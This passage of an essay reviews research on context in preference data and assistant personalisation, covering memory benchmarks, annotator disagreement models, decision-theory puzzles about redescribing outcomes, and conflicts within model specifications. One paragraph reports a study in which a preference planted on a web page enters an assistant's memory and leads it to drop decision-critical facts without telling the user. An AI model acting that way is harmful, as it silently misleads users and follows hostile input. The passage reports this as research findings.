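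| Kimi K3 | 57.6 points | 56.9 points | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 points | 58.0 points | 5.7% | 10.3% |

GPT-6 Astra improved most, but it still followed the preference in both situations in 54 per cent of pairs. Shortening the list of stored preferences from 16 to 5 made little difference to selection.

"Use it when relevant" may be the wrong instruction, and this may be part of the difficulty. A classifier that saw the situation labelled the preference relevant on both sides of 98.6 per cent of pairs. This is reasonable, since a taste for hot food is relevant to any question about what to order. When separately asked whether to apply the preference, the same classifier answered yes in 87.9 per cent of the situations where it applied and 25.2 per cent of those where it did not, a gap almost as large as the best model's in the selection test. Making this second decision before writing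 might therefore help, but Lu and colleagues have not yet tested it on written replies.

Instructions worked much better in another benchmark. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, had assistants write formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official, for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis or a nickname. Three annotators decided which preferences suited each message, and the benchmark kept only those on which all three agreed. All ten models could list every stored preference, yet they used between 38 and 86 per cent of the ones they should have left out. An instruction to apply only suitable preferences cut this rate sharply for some models:

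| Model | Unsuitable preferences used | Same, with the instruction | Suitable preferences used | Same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Here the models became more selective rather than just using fewer preferences overall. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, but these four don't fit that description even without the instruction. They used suitable preferences at nearly the same rate as one another, while their use of unsuitable ones ranged from 41 to 86 per cent.

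The two benchmarks used different models, but the tasks probably explain some of the contrast. An assistant can remove the jokes from a letter without changing the rest, but if it sets aside a user's taste in coffee, it has to find something else to recommend. The context is also obvious from the recipient of a formal letter, whereas in PairPref the assistant has to interpret a detail to recognize it.

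### Finding the preference that fits

Both benchmarks give the assistant the preference, and it must decide whether to use it. An assistant may instead have to work out which preference applies in the current context. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants classical methods emphasised in a paper with Dr. Chen and computational ones in a paper with Dr. Park. The benchmark has 756 histories of simulated users, each with eight earlier conversations in which the user's feedback gradually reveals such preferences. The model reads these conversations and a new request, then infers what the user will want.

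The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified 64.6 per cent of what the user wanted, and 49.1 per cent of its inferences were correct. When it was given only the earlier conversations that shared the new request's context and preference, these figures rose to 84.5 and 69.6 per cent. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right context. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that in 86 per cent of them the model had used the preference from a different context.

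Models also did better when the relevant conversations came last. Favoring the latest conversation helps when a user's preferences change over time, but it may be wrong when preferences vary with context. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may search a history better.

Acting on the preference was easier in CUPID. Another model scored how well the replies satisfied the user's preference, giving between 7.4 and 9.7 out of 10 when the models knew the preference and between 4.8 and 7.7 when they had to infer it. This is consistent with PairPref, where the assistant has trouble when it knows a preference and should not act on it, because CUPID always asks for a reply that satisfies a preference.

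A model can also follow a preference only in part. RPEval, the benchmark in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), has models decide whether to ignore a preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. A preference for challenging hiking routes, for example, suits a solo trip better than a family outing with children. In a context function, then, the context may change a preference's weight without switching it off.

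The summaries show the risk of applying a stored preference everywhere. *Prefers short answers* may accurately record what a user wanted from phone alerts, but it would lead the assistant to write a summary for the user's specialist as if it were a phone alert. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests this by keeping the facts and the question fixed and adding a preference for short, simple answers to the assistant's memory. It reports that such preferences make models leave out information that is critical to a decision, without telling the user. In some of its tests, the user never expressed the preference. It was planted in a line on a web page, and the assistant could copy it into its own notes.

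One remedy is to store the context with the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) argues that an assistant's memory should record where each preference applies and whether it is still current. Another is to train a reward model on people's judgements about when an assistant should use what it remembers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does this by collecting preferences between replies that use a user's stored information in different ways. Those judgements can also depend on context, since a user may like having their tastes mentioned in a restaurant recommendation but resent it in a letter to their landlord.

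## What comparison data can reveal about context

An assistant can store a preference with its context only if someone recorded the context. If nobody did and the labels conflict, a service might still try to infer from the labels whether its annotators had different uses in mind.

### What anonymous labels leave open

The model that Saravanan and colleagues use to prove that an even split has several possible explanations also shows exactly how much anonymous labels leave open. Count a choice of summary a as +1 and a choice of b as −1, and let $m$ be the average answer that one annotator would give if we could ask the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

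- $\mu$, the average of $m$ over all annotators, which shows how far the population leans towards a;
- $\tau$, the variance of $m$ between annotators, which measures lasting disagreement;
- $\alpha$, the share of answers that would be abstentions if the interface allowed them.

The model assumes that annotators without a preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. Anonymous labels then determine only $\mu$, because the share choosing a is $(1+\mu)/2$. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

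$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For an even split, $\mu$ is 0, and the three populations are the extreme cases:

| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers at random | 0 | 0 |
| Half always choose a, half always choose b | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 |

For summaries a and b, the 65 per cent share gives $\mu = 0.3$. Lasting disagreement could then be anything from 0 to 0.91, and the share of abstentions anything from 0 to 70 per cent.

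More labels of the same kind don't narrow these ranges, because the labels have the same distribution whether there are two lasting camps or everyone wavers. If a test returns "two lasting camps" with probability $q$ when the camps exist, it also does so with probability $q$ when everyone wavers. It is right with probability $q$ in the first population and $1-q$ in the second, so it can't be right more than half the time in both.

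### Repeated labels and abstentions

Asking the same annotator again breaks the tie between these populations. Two labels from different people disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. Two labels from the same person disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$, because both answers share that person's leaning. Subtracting gives

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here is an invented population comparing a with b:

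| Annotators | Share | Choose a | Change their answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Always choose b | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Have no preference and toss a coin | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Picture a new use each time | 20% | 65% | 45.5% |

The anonymous labels favour a by 65 to 35, as before. Two annotators drawn at random disagree 45.5 per cent of the time. An annotator asked twice changes their answer 19.1 per cent of the time. The coin-tossers account for 10 points of this, and those who picture a new use account for the other 9.1. The two rates differ by 26.4 points, so $\tau$ is 0.528.

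If the interface also lets people abstain, 20 per cent do, while 55 per cent choose a and 25 per cent choose b. The service then has all three quantities. It needs the abstain option to measure the share of abstentions, and repeated comparisons to detect the lasting disagreement.

The service needs many labels to make these estimates for each query. With 100 anonymous labels and 100 repeated pairs, the standard error of $\tau$ in this example is about 0.1. The worst-case guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove requires far more data, about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 anonymous labels, to classify one query correctly with 95 per cent probability when $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each 0.1 away from the cut-off. But the service can average the gap between the two disagreement rates over queries, so a few hundred queries with one repeat each could show how much lasting disagreement a whole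 dataset contains.

The formula also depends on how people answer. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Annotators without a preference may not choose at random. If they pick whichever reply comes first, showing the replies in a fresh random order each time makes their choices effectively random. But if they always pick the shorter reply, shuffling doesn't help, and their habit will look like a preference.

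### Context that changes between two answers

The model does not represent context separately, so it cannot distinguish the last group in the table from people who always prefer a but click on the wrong reply 35 per cent of the time. Some of the 60 per cent who never change may picture the same use every time, and Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that such stable differences in how people interpret the task can cause lasting disagreement.

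They propose using the estimates to decide what to do about a conflict. If many people abstain, the system should ask for more information or abstain itself. If lasting disagreement is high, it should personalise, and if both are low, it should treat the conflict as noise. Now suppose every annotator pictures a new use each time, in the proportions of the running example. Both $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are 0, so under this rule the system should treat the conflict as noise. The service would then follow the 65 per cent majority and send $a$ to every specialist, although no annotator made a mistake.

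The delay between the two answers also affects what counts as lasting. An annotator who pictures phone alerts all morning will give the same answer an hour later, but perhaps not a month later. Repeating the question at several delays could reveal this shift, but people also forget their earlier answers over time, which produces the same pattern.

### Choosing among three replies

Asking people to choose from three replies can reveal something about a context that lasts for only one answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies annotators of unknown types, who weight known features of a reply differently. The aim is to learn how these weights vary in the population when each person answers once.

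In general, pairwise comparisons alone are not enough to recover annotators' different feature weights. Suppose half the annotators have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite ones. Whenever one half chooses a reply with probability $p$, the other half chooses it with probability $1-p$, so every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any of the features.

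Adding a third summary, c, distinguishes annotators with opposing preferences about length from annotators who don't care about it. Suppose annotators judge the summaries only by length, with a scoring 1, c scoring 0 and b scoring −1. Half give length a weight of 3 and half a weight of −3. When they choose the best of the three, a and b each get about 48 per cent of the choices, and c gets 5 per cent. If nobody cared about length, each summary would get a third.

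Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox and colleagues. One choice among at least three replies from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that:

- utility is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several options;
- the replies vary enough in every feature, including some that barely differ;
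- the weights do not depend on which replies a person sees;
- extreme weights are sufficiently rare.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, find the same divide in a model where the utilities of all replies follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise choices cannot show how the utilities are correlated, such as whether people who like reply a also tend to like reply c. If all replies have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations are. When people instead choose the best of three replies, their choices determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero and scale of utility.

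Both results describe differences between people, but when each person answers only once, the weights could equally reflect the use that person had in mind at that moment. In a three-way choice, the annotator then judges all three replies in the same context, even if they would picture a different one tomorrow. Three-way choices can therefore show structure that would look like noise if annotators judged the same pair repeatedly, provided that the third reply doesn't change how they judge the other two.

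If nobody makes errors, the pairwise shares in the running example, which sum to exactly 2, fit only one mixture of orders. Most sets of shares fit more than one. For example, if every pair splits evenly, half the annotators may rank the summaries a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, or half may rank them b, c, a and the other half a, c, b.

Even if the service recovered the mixture perfectly, it would not learn which context each part represents. It would learn that 35 per cent of judgements follow the order b, c, a, but not that those judgements are for specialists' files.

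Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities choosing among phrases from a personality questionnaire. Personality 2 was the exact opposite of personality 1. Their method alternates between estimating each annotator's type and training a separate language model for each type. The accuracy on new choices was:

| Training data | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
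|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two phrases per user | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three phrases per user | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types and plenty of data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three phrases improved results for the opposing personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results remained far below those achieved with known types. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in each answer, which ranks one phrase above two others.

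Pairwise comparisons can be enough to recover a person's weights if the same person answers many of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the weights follow from the person's choice probabilities on a sufficiently varied set of pairs, at least as many as there are weights. A model with ten features would need at least ten such pairs, with several labels on each to estimate the probabilities. This becomes impractical for a real reward model, which has thousands of features.

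### Why average utility stays hidden

The service can know how often each order occurs and still not know which summary is best on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic procedure can always rank replies by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels on every pair. They assume that judges always pick the better reply for the context they have in mind, so a choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength.

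In the summary example, raising a's utility in a phone alert from 2 to 2.5 changes which summary is best on average but doesn't change any of the labels. A procedure that receives identical labels must return the same ranking in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Noisy judges don't solve this problem when the labels are anonymous, even though under the Bradley-Terry model people waver less when they care more. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove this for any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with utility, provided there are at least two types of people.

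Suppose everyone prefers a to b by 0.48 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 62 per cent of labels favour a. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of people prefer a by 2 points and 30 per cent prefer b by 6. Then 62 per cent of labels still favour a, but b has the higher average utility, by 0.4 points. The minority chooses b almost every time, so its labels would reveal its strong preference if we could see them separately, but pooling hides this.

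A little information about annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues pair each label with another from the same person and train a model to predict the two together. The model can then estimate how much the probability of choosing a reply varies between people, which is a quarter of $\tau$. The two labels need not concern the same query, so an annotator code in the dataset may be enough if the model generalises well. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct direct preference optimisation, but the correction is approximate and works best when people's preferences are close to the average.

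With still more information, the average becomes learnable. Suppose there are three equally common types of people, and one person of each type labels every query. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one person chooses a are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much more utility a has for that person. The three choose independently, so

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose }a)}{P(\text{all choose }b)}=e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\Delta_3}$$

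If the differences are 1, 1 and −3, about half of the individual labels favour each summary. But unanimous choices of b are 2.7 times as common as unanimous choices of a, which shows that b has the higher average utility.

The method discards most of the data in this example, since only 9 per cent of the queries get a unanimous answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, a broad class of direct training methods can reliably find the best policy only by discarding every query on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste but requires more training.

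In a test on a real dataset, with labels from simulated judges who liked long, short or medium-length text, the unanimity method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. However, the method depends on judges sometimes giving different answers about the same pair, as the simulated judges did. In the summaries example, specialists' annotators always choose b over a and the others never do, so the annotators never all agree and the method provides no information about that pair.

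### Response times

How long someone takes to choose may show how strong their preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times, along with a few choices, to adapt a reward model to new types of people without retraining it. The paper describes adaptation from choices alone as impossible, even with unlimited data.

Their proof covers only a simple transformer with one layer of linear attention, and shows that it gives wrong probabilities for some types of people. Suppose replies differ in a single feature. The model averages a person's past choices, coded as +1 and −1, and multiplies the result by a fixed number learned in training. If the training users prefer a reply by 1 point, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, so their average choice is 0.46 and the right multiplier is 2.16. A new user who prefers it by 3 points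 has an average choice of 0.91, so the model estimates a preference of 1.96 points and predicts that the user will choose the reply 88 per cent of the time, when the correct figure is 95.

The labels contained the information, since the log-odds of 95 per cent are about 3, but the linear model couldn't use it. Chidambaram and colleagues likewise found that enough varied pairs determine one person's weights, so the theorem doesn't show that every learner must fail.

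The proposed remedy treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A running total drifts towards the better reply at a speed equal to the difference in utility, with random fluctuations, and the person chooses when it reaches a boundary. In this drift-diffusion model, the difference in utility is

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{average choice}}{2\times\text{average response time}}$$

The simple transformer can work with this ratio, because it grows in proportion to $\Delta$. The experiments also included GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a study in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks:

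| GPT-2's accuracy | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, familiar types | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated users, new type | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, familiar people | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Food choices, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food results use 16 past choices per prediction. Response times helped most with new people, which is what the method is for.

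However, the formula requires averages over many annotators of the same type answering the same query. If we pool different types or contexts, its estimate can be badly wrong. Response times are always positive, so the ratio always favours the reply the majority chose. For the earlier population in which 70 per cent prefer a by 2 points and 30 per cent prefer b by 6, the formula gives 0.74 in favour of a, although the average preference favours b by 0.4.

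Reading also makes response times harder to use. People can compare two snacks at a glance, but when they compare two summaries, they spend most of the time reading. The experts who judged professional work for GDPval took over an hour per comparison. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably.

### What a data collector should record

The easiest useful records to keep are those the labelling software already has: a code for each annotator, the date and time, the version of the instructions, and every reply on the screen with its position. The annotator code matters most, because without it nobody can link two labels from the same person. It also helps to record the time spent choosing, preferably separately from the time spent reading.

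For a sample of queries, the collector should have the same annotators compare the replies again after several days, in a new random order, and have other annotators label the same queries. Some annotators should rank three replies instead of choosing between two. If they judge all three with the same use in mind, the ranking records how the replies compare for that use, whereas separate pairwise choices may each reflect a different use.

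None of this identifies the context, so the collector should also state the intended use, or ask for it if it is unknown. Stating it is more reliable than asking afterwards, when annotators may invent a use that fits their choice. To measure how much the use matters, the collector could show people the same pair twice, with a random half given the same stated use both times and the other half given two different uses. If 10 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second change their answer, the difference of 50 percentage points is the effect of changing the use, because random assignment spreads errors and wavering evenly across both groups.

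Annotators who abstain should give a reason, such as "equally good", "I can't judge" or "it depends on the use". A tie needs no further work, and a query that one annotator can't judge should go to another. If many annotators answer that it depends on the use, the collector should state the intended use in the prompt before paying for more labels.

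## The limits of specifying a context function

A data collector who records the intended use of every query must first decide which uses to list, how finely to divide them, and what to do when two seem to apply. There are several reasons to think nobody can do this completely. Some are limits in principle that would remain even with unlimited data and honest users, while others are practical difficulties that more labels or more care would reduce.

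### A separate context for every pair

If context can explain any reversal, it may explain too much:

1. A context function may give every pair of replies its own context.
2. In each context, it may rank the reply that the judge chose above the other one.
3. Some context function therefore fits any set of choices.
4. A theory that fits every possible set of choices predicts none of them.

Ten summaries make 45 pairs, so there are about 35 trillion possible patterns of choices. Only 3.6 million of these, about one in ten million, fit a single ranking. A function with a separate context for each pair can fit all 35 trillion, so fitting it to 44 choices doesn't help predict the 45th.

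The philosopher John Broome raised this problem for decision theory in *Weighing goods* (1991). *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his main example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if "staying at home" and "staying at home like a coward" are two different outcomes, with the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom.

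Redescribing outcomes in this way can make anyone's preferences transitive. Suppose a judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. If we treat "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" as different outcomes, we can rank the first above b and the second below c, which gives the judge a consistent ranking. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Even Herb's preferences are transitive under a fine enough description, so requiring transitivity no longer rules out any preferences.

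Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A summary sent to someone reading on a phone is a different outcome from the same summary sent to a specialist, because the two readers need different things. Moving the summary from the left of the screen to the right does not make it a different outcome, so a judge whose choices form a cycle because of screen position is inconsistent. Transitivity then again rules out some patterns of choice.

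Broome bases this standard on what is good, so a difference counts if it changes how good the outcome is. He explains in his preface that he works with good rather than preferences, which allows for cases where a person's preferences don't determine what is good for them.

*Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), an essay by Broome, discusses followers of David Hume who believe that no single preference is irrational, though some combinations are. These moderate Humeans cannot accept Broome's remedy, because it requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes whatever else they prefer. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's conclusion that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". A developer has the same choice, because checking whether labels are consistent cannot replace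 a judgement about which differences between situations matter.

Filipović doubts that goodness settles the difficult cases. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We can say whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome only if we already know whether it is a good enough reason for his preference, which is what we were supposed to use the standard to decide. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred doesn't.

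Mamou would let the person choosing decide what is relevant. He holds that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, which leaves nothing to redescribe. Decision theory therefore can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate, and Mamou proposes a separate theory for that. But Herb does care whether Volkswagen is on offer, so by his own standard its availability is relevant. Filipović concludes that a standard based on the person's own interests permits almost any preference cycle, while an outside standard needs a further theory of what matters.

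James Dreier proposed a test that lies between these two. We ask Maurice whether he would prefer the mountains or home if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would stay at home, his ranking is genuine. Filipović objects that Herb could also pass such a test. Mamou objects that a reasonable person could fail it. His example is a woman who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but for a reason that concerns a different pair. She loves skiing and Rome, but she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, so asking her about cowardice and mountains would not address her reason.

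The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a framework by Dietrich and List that at least makes the standard explicit. It sorts the properties that can affect a preference into those of the option, those of the option in a particular context, and those of the context. Someone would still have to list which properties may count, but a developer could do so in these terms, for example by including the reader's profession and excluding the position on the screen.

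The argument is much weaker if the aim is only to predict choices. If we fix the contexts before looking at the labels and require the function to treat every specialist's file alike, the labels can prove it wrong. We can test even unknown contexts if they don't depend on the pair, because the three shares in a cycle then cannot add up to more than 2. Pair-dependent contexts are also testable if the rule that selects them is fixed in advance, as in Bower and Balzano's model of salient features. Koch and colleagues formalize the same point. People who care about what a rejected option would have brought can have preferences that satisfy all the usual axioms over full descriptions of what happened and what would have happened, even if those preferences look intransitive when we describe only what happened.

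When the goal is prediction, careful design avoids an empty context function. But emptiness is a limit in principle for anyone who wants to know which preference reversals a model should respect, because no set of comparisons contains the standard for judging them.

### How finely to divide contexts

Suppose the developer has chosen which properties may count. There is still a question of how many distinctions to draw:

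1. In a coarse context, people can still sensibly prefer different replies.
2. A finer division removes some of these conflicts but makes it harder to infer which context applies.
3. The finest contexts name the preferred reply, and inferring one of those is as hard as writing the reply.
4. No division therefore makes both parts of the context function easy.

An invented case illustrates the trade-off that Pitis and colleagues suggest. Suppose that four in five specialists read their files at leisure and prefer summary b to a, while the fifth reads them in an emergency and prefers a. If the service treats "specialist's file" as a single context, it does best by always sending b, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If it instead divides the context into leisure and emergency and guesses which one applies, it is right as often as its guesses are, so the division helps only if more than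 80 per cent of them are correct.

A service with an accurate estimate of the reliability of its guesses can do better than this by continuing to send b unless the evidence of an emergency is strong. Even when the evidence is usually weak, the finer division does harm only if the service overestimates how reliable its guesses are.

The best reply to the argument is that a useful context applies to many prompts. If the service summarises 1,000 studies in the same three styles, knowing that the reader is a specialist settles 3,000 comparisons, whereas a context that specifies the right reply settles only the comparisons for one study. If there are fewer contexts than possible replies, as Pitis and colleagues expect, a wide range of useful divisions lies between the two extremes.

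However, the number of contexts also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about the reader and the purpose define 1,024 contexts, so a dataset of 40,000 queries would have only about 39 for each. Twenty facts define more than a million. A model doesn't have to learn every combination separately if each fact has its own effect, as in the earlier example where nine weights reproduced all three orders, but it does if the facts interact. For example, a specialist reading on a phone may want a single line with the dose instead of the specialist's usual summary or the usual phone alert.

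Broome's principle suggests that we can stop dividing a context when no further fact about the situation would make it reasonable to reverse the preference. In Sen's terms, the judgement within that context would then be basic. Since no number of cases can show that a judgement is basic, we can never prove that a division is fine enough.

That last point is a limit in principle, but a mild one, because an incomplete context function can still prevent most of the mistakes that come from ignoring context. The rest of the argument concerns a practical drawback, whose size depends on how much the service gains from each distinction and how reliably it can tell which side a request falls on.

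### When people disagree about the context

Context is supposed to explain why people disagree about replies, but people can disagree about contexts too:

1. Two people who prefer different replies may agree once they know which context applies.
2. They may also disagree about which context applies.
3. A rule for settling this disagreement needs interpretation, and they may interpret it differently.
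4. Adding rules therefore never guarantees agreement.

The usual counterargument is that people agree more about contexts than about replies. The annotators for PairPref almost always agreed on whether a stored preference applied, but the researchers had rewritten many of the pairs beforehand.

The reply can also be false, as in the running example. When annotators have to guess where a summary is going, two of them guess the same use only 34.5 per cent of the time ($0.40^2+0.35^2+0.25^2$) and agree on the choice between a and b 54.5 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to chance, which is about 33 per cent with three options and 50 per cent with two. If the annotators can see that the summary is for a specialist's file, both figures rise to 100 per cent. Agreement depends on whether annotators have the relevant fact, and asking them about the context instead of the summary doesn't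 supply it.

Sometimes no fact would settle which preference should take priority. An alert about a drug's side effects sent to a specialist's phone is both a phone alert and a document for a specialist. People can agree on this and still disagree about whether brevity or completeness should come first.

AI developers face this problem when they write model specifications and constitutions, which set out how a model should behave. Such a document works as a written context function. It describes which principles apply to a request, and those principles are supposed to determine which reply is better. If two principles apply and favour different replies, the document needs a further rule.

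*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked for cases without a clear rule. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations and had three reasoning models write scenarios in which two values conflict. They then classified replies from twelve leading language models by the values each reply favoured. Strong disagreement among the models on a scenario pointed to problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, including principles that contradict one another in particular situations.

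*Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that the problems were widespread and included ambiguous wording as well as contradictions. It also says that when principles conflict or leave a case open, annotators and training algorithms have a good deal of discretion over how to rank replies in preference data.

These tests show that written specifications leave conflicts unsettled, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to produce conflicts. Disagreement between models is indirect evidence that a specification is unclear. Two models may disagree even when the specification is clear, because their developers trained them differently. Disagreement between models trained on the same specification, which *Mind the Gap* also mentions, is better evidence. Agreement doesn't prove that a specification is clear, since models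 may share a habit that the specification doesn't cover.

*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) therefore examines the document itself for incompatible instructions before anybody uses it to train or evaluate a model. This avoids blaming the document for a model's quirks. But the checker is also a language model that has to interpret the principles. If it reports a contradiction between "be brief" and "be complete", the developer may answer that it is obvious which one takes priority in an emergency.

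A developer could try to prevent conflicts by ranking the principles. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* mentions research from 2026 in which detailed rankings of values improved alignment. Ranking is less work than writing a rule for every conflict, since 3,307 values form almost 5.5 million pairs. But the right ranking can change with the context. For example, brevity can matter more than completeness in a phone alert but less in a specialist's file. If the developer instead writes a separate priority rule for each pair of principles, the rules can form a cycle.

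Each new layer of rules can still leave fewer cases open. Suppose a specification settles 80 per cent of requests, and a rule about conflicts settles 80 per cent of the remainder. That leaves 4 per cent, and another equally effective rule would leave less than 1 per cent. Later rules will probably settle a smaller share, though, because they apply to the cases that earlier rules couldn't settle.

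In those cases, somebody can make the final decision. A user can say that the alert should be brief, or a developer can decide that safety information always comes first. Courts settle disputes about the meaning of laws in much the same way. Such a decision stops the regress without showing that the answer is right. No document can, even in principle, settle every question about its own application. How much this matters depends on how many requests require such a decision, which the existing tests don't measure.

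### Comparing utilities across contexts

Even a perfect list of contexts with an agreed probability for each one doesn't always determine the best reply:

1. When the context is uncertain, a system has to weigh a gain in one context against a loss in another.
2. To weigh them, it needs to measure both on the same scale.
3. Preferences within each context don't fix a common scale.
4. The preferences and probabilities together therefore don't determine the best reply.

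Suppose the first of two replies is better by 1 point in a context with probability 0.7, and worse by 2 points in a context with probability 0.3. Its average advantage is

$$0.7\cdot 1+0.3\cdot(-2)=0.1$$

so the system should choose it. Now double all the utilities in the second context. Every reply keeps its place in both contexts, but the average becomes

$$0.7\cdot 1+0.3\cdot(-4)=-0.5$$

and the system should choose the other reply.

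Pitis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model within each context, so the size of the majority determines the size of the difference. If 73 per cent of judges prefer the first reply in one context and 88 per cent prefer the second reply in the other, the differences are 1 and −2.

As noted earlier, this works only if judges are equally noisy in every context. To see why, we can give each context its own noise level $t_z$:

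$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid z)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta_z}{t_z}\right)$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the first reply's utility minus the second's in context $z$. The labels determine only the ratio $\Delta_z/t_z$. If judges in the second context are twice as noisy, a majority of 88 per cent there means a difference of 4 points, not 2. With the noise in the first context fixed at 1, the possibilities include:

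| Noise in the second context | Majority for the second reply | Difference in the second context | Average advantage of the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | −1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 88% | −2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 88% | −4 | −0.5 |

The labels are the same in every row, but the best reply changes once the second context is about 17 per cent noisier than the first. Differences of that size seem quite likely if, for example, specialists compare the long summaries carefully and crowdworkers compare phone alerts in a few seconds. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of each majority, but it would not separate noise from utility.

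One alternative is to normalise the utilities, so that the worst reply in each context has utility 0 and the best has 1. The average then doesn't depend on the original units. For the two replies above, the first has an average of 0.7 and the second 0.3, however large the original differences are. But normalising treats the gap between the best and the worst reply as equally important in every context, so a slightly clumsy alert would count the same as a dangerous omission from a medical file.

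In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) study how to combine the preferences of several people, but we can apply their results to contexts by treating each request as one person. They require that the combined preferences are rational, respect unanimous preferences, and don't depend on who holds which preference. Two kinds of normalisation satisfy these conditions. One assigns 0 to the worst option currently on offer and 1 to the best, and the other assigns them to the worst and best of all possible options.

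If we normalise over the options on offer, adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. With all three summaries, b averages 0.55, a averages 0.525 and c averages 0.425. With only two options, this method is a majority vote. If we remove c, a therefore averages 0.65 and b averages 0.35, because a is the better of the two for phone alerts and leaflets.

Peitler and Schlag describe a case in which that goes badly wrong. Four children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. A fifth child dies under the first plan and recovers from an illness under the second. Normalising over these two plans gives the first a total of 4 and the second 1. If we also consider possible plans under which each of the other children would die, losing one toy becomes a tiny part of each of their scales. The second plan's total then rises to almost 5, while the first's stays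 at 4.

But normalising over all possible options requires a list of them. Suppose the service adds a fourth summary that gives the wrong dose. In a specialist's file, it would be 8 points below the worst of the other three, while elsewhere it would be no worse than the least suitable summary. Although nobody would send it, it stretches the scale for the specialist's file so much that the differences between a, b and c there almost disappear, and a overtakes b by 0.805 to 0.55. Peitler and Schlag warn about a related method in which the planner freely chooses the relevant outcomes. Without further restrictions, the planner could choose outcomes that justify nearly any decision.

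Their condition that it makes no difference who holds which preference is also less convincing for contexts than for people. We may have good reason to treat all people alike, but not to treat a request from an emergency ward like any other.

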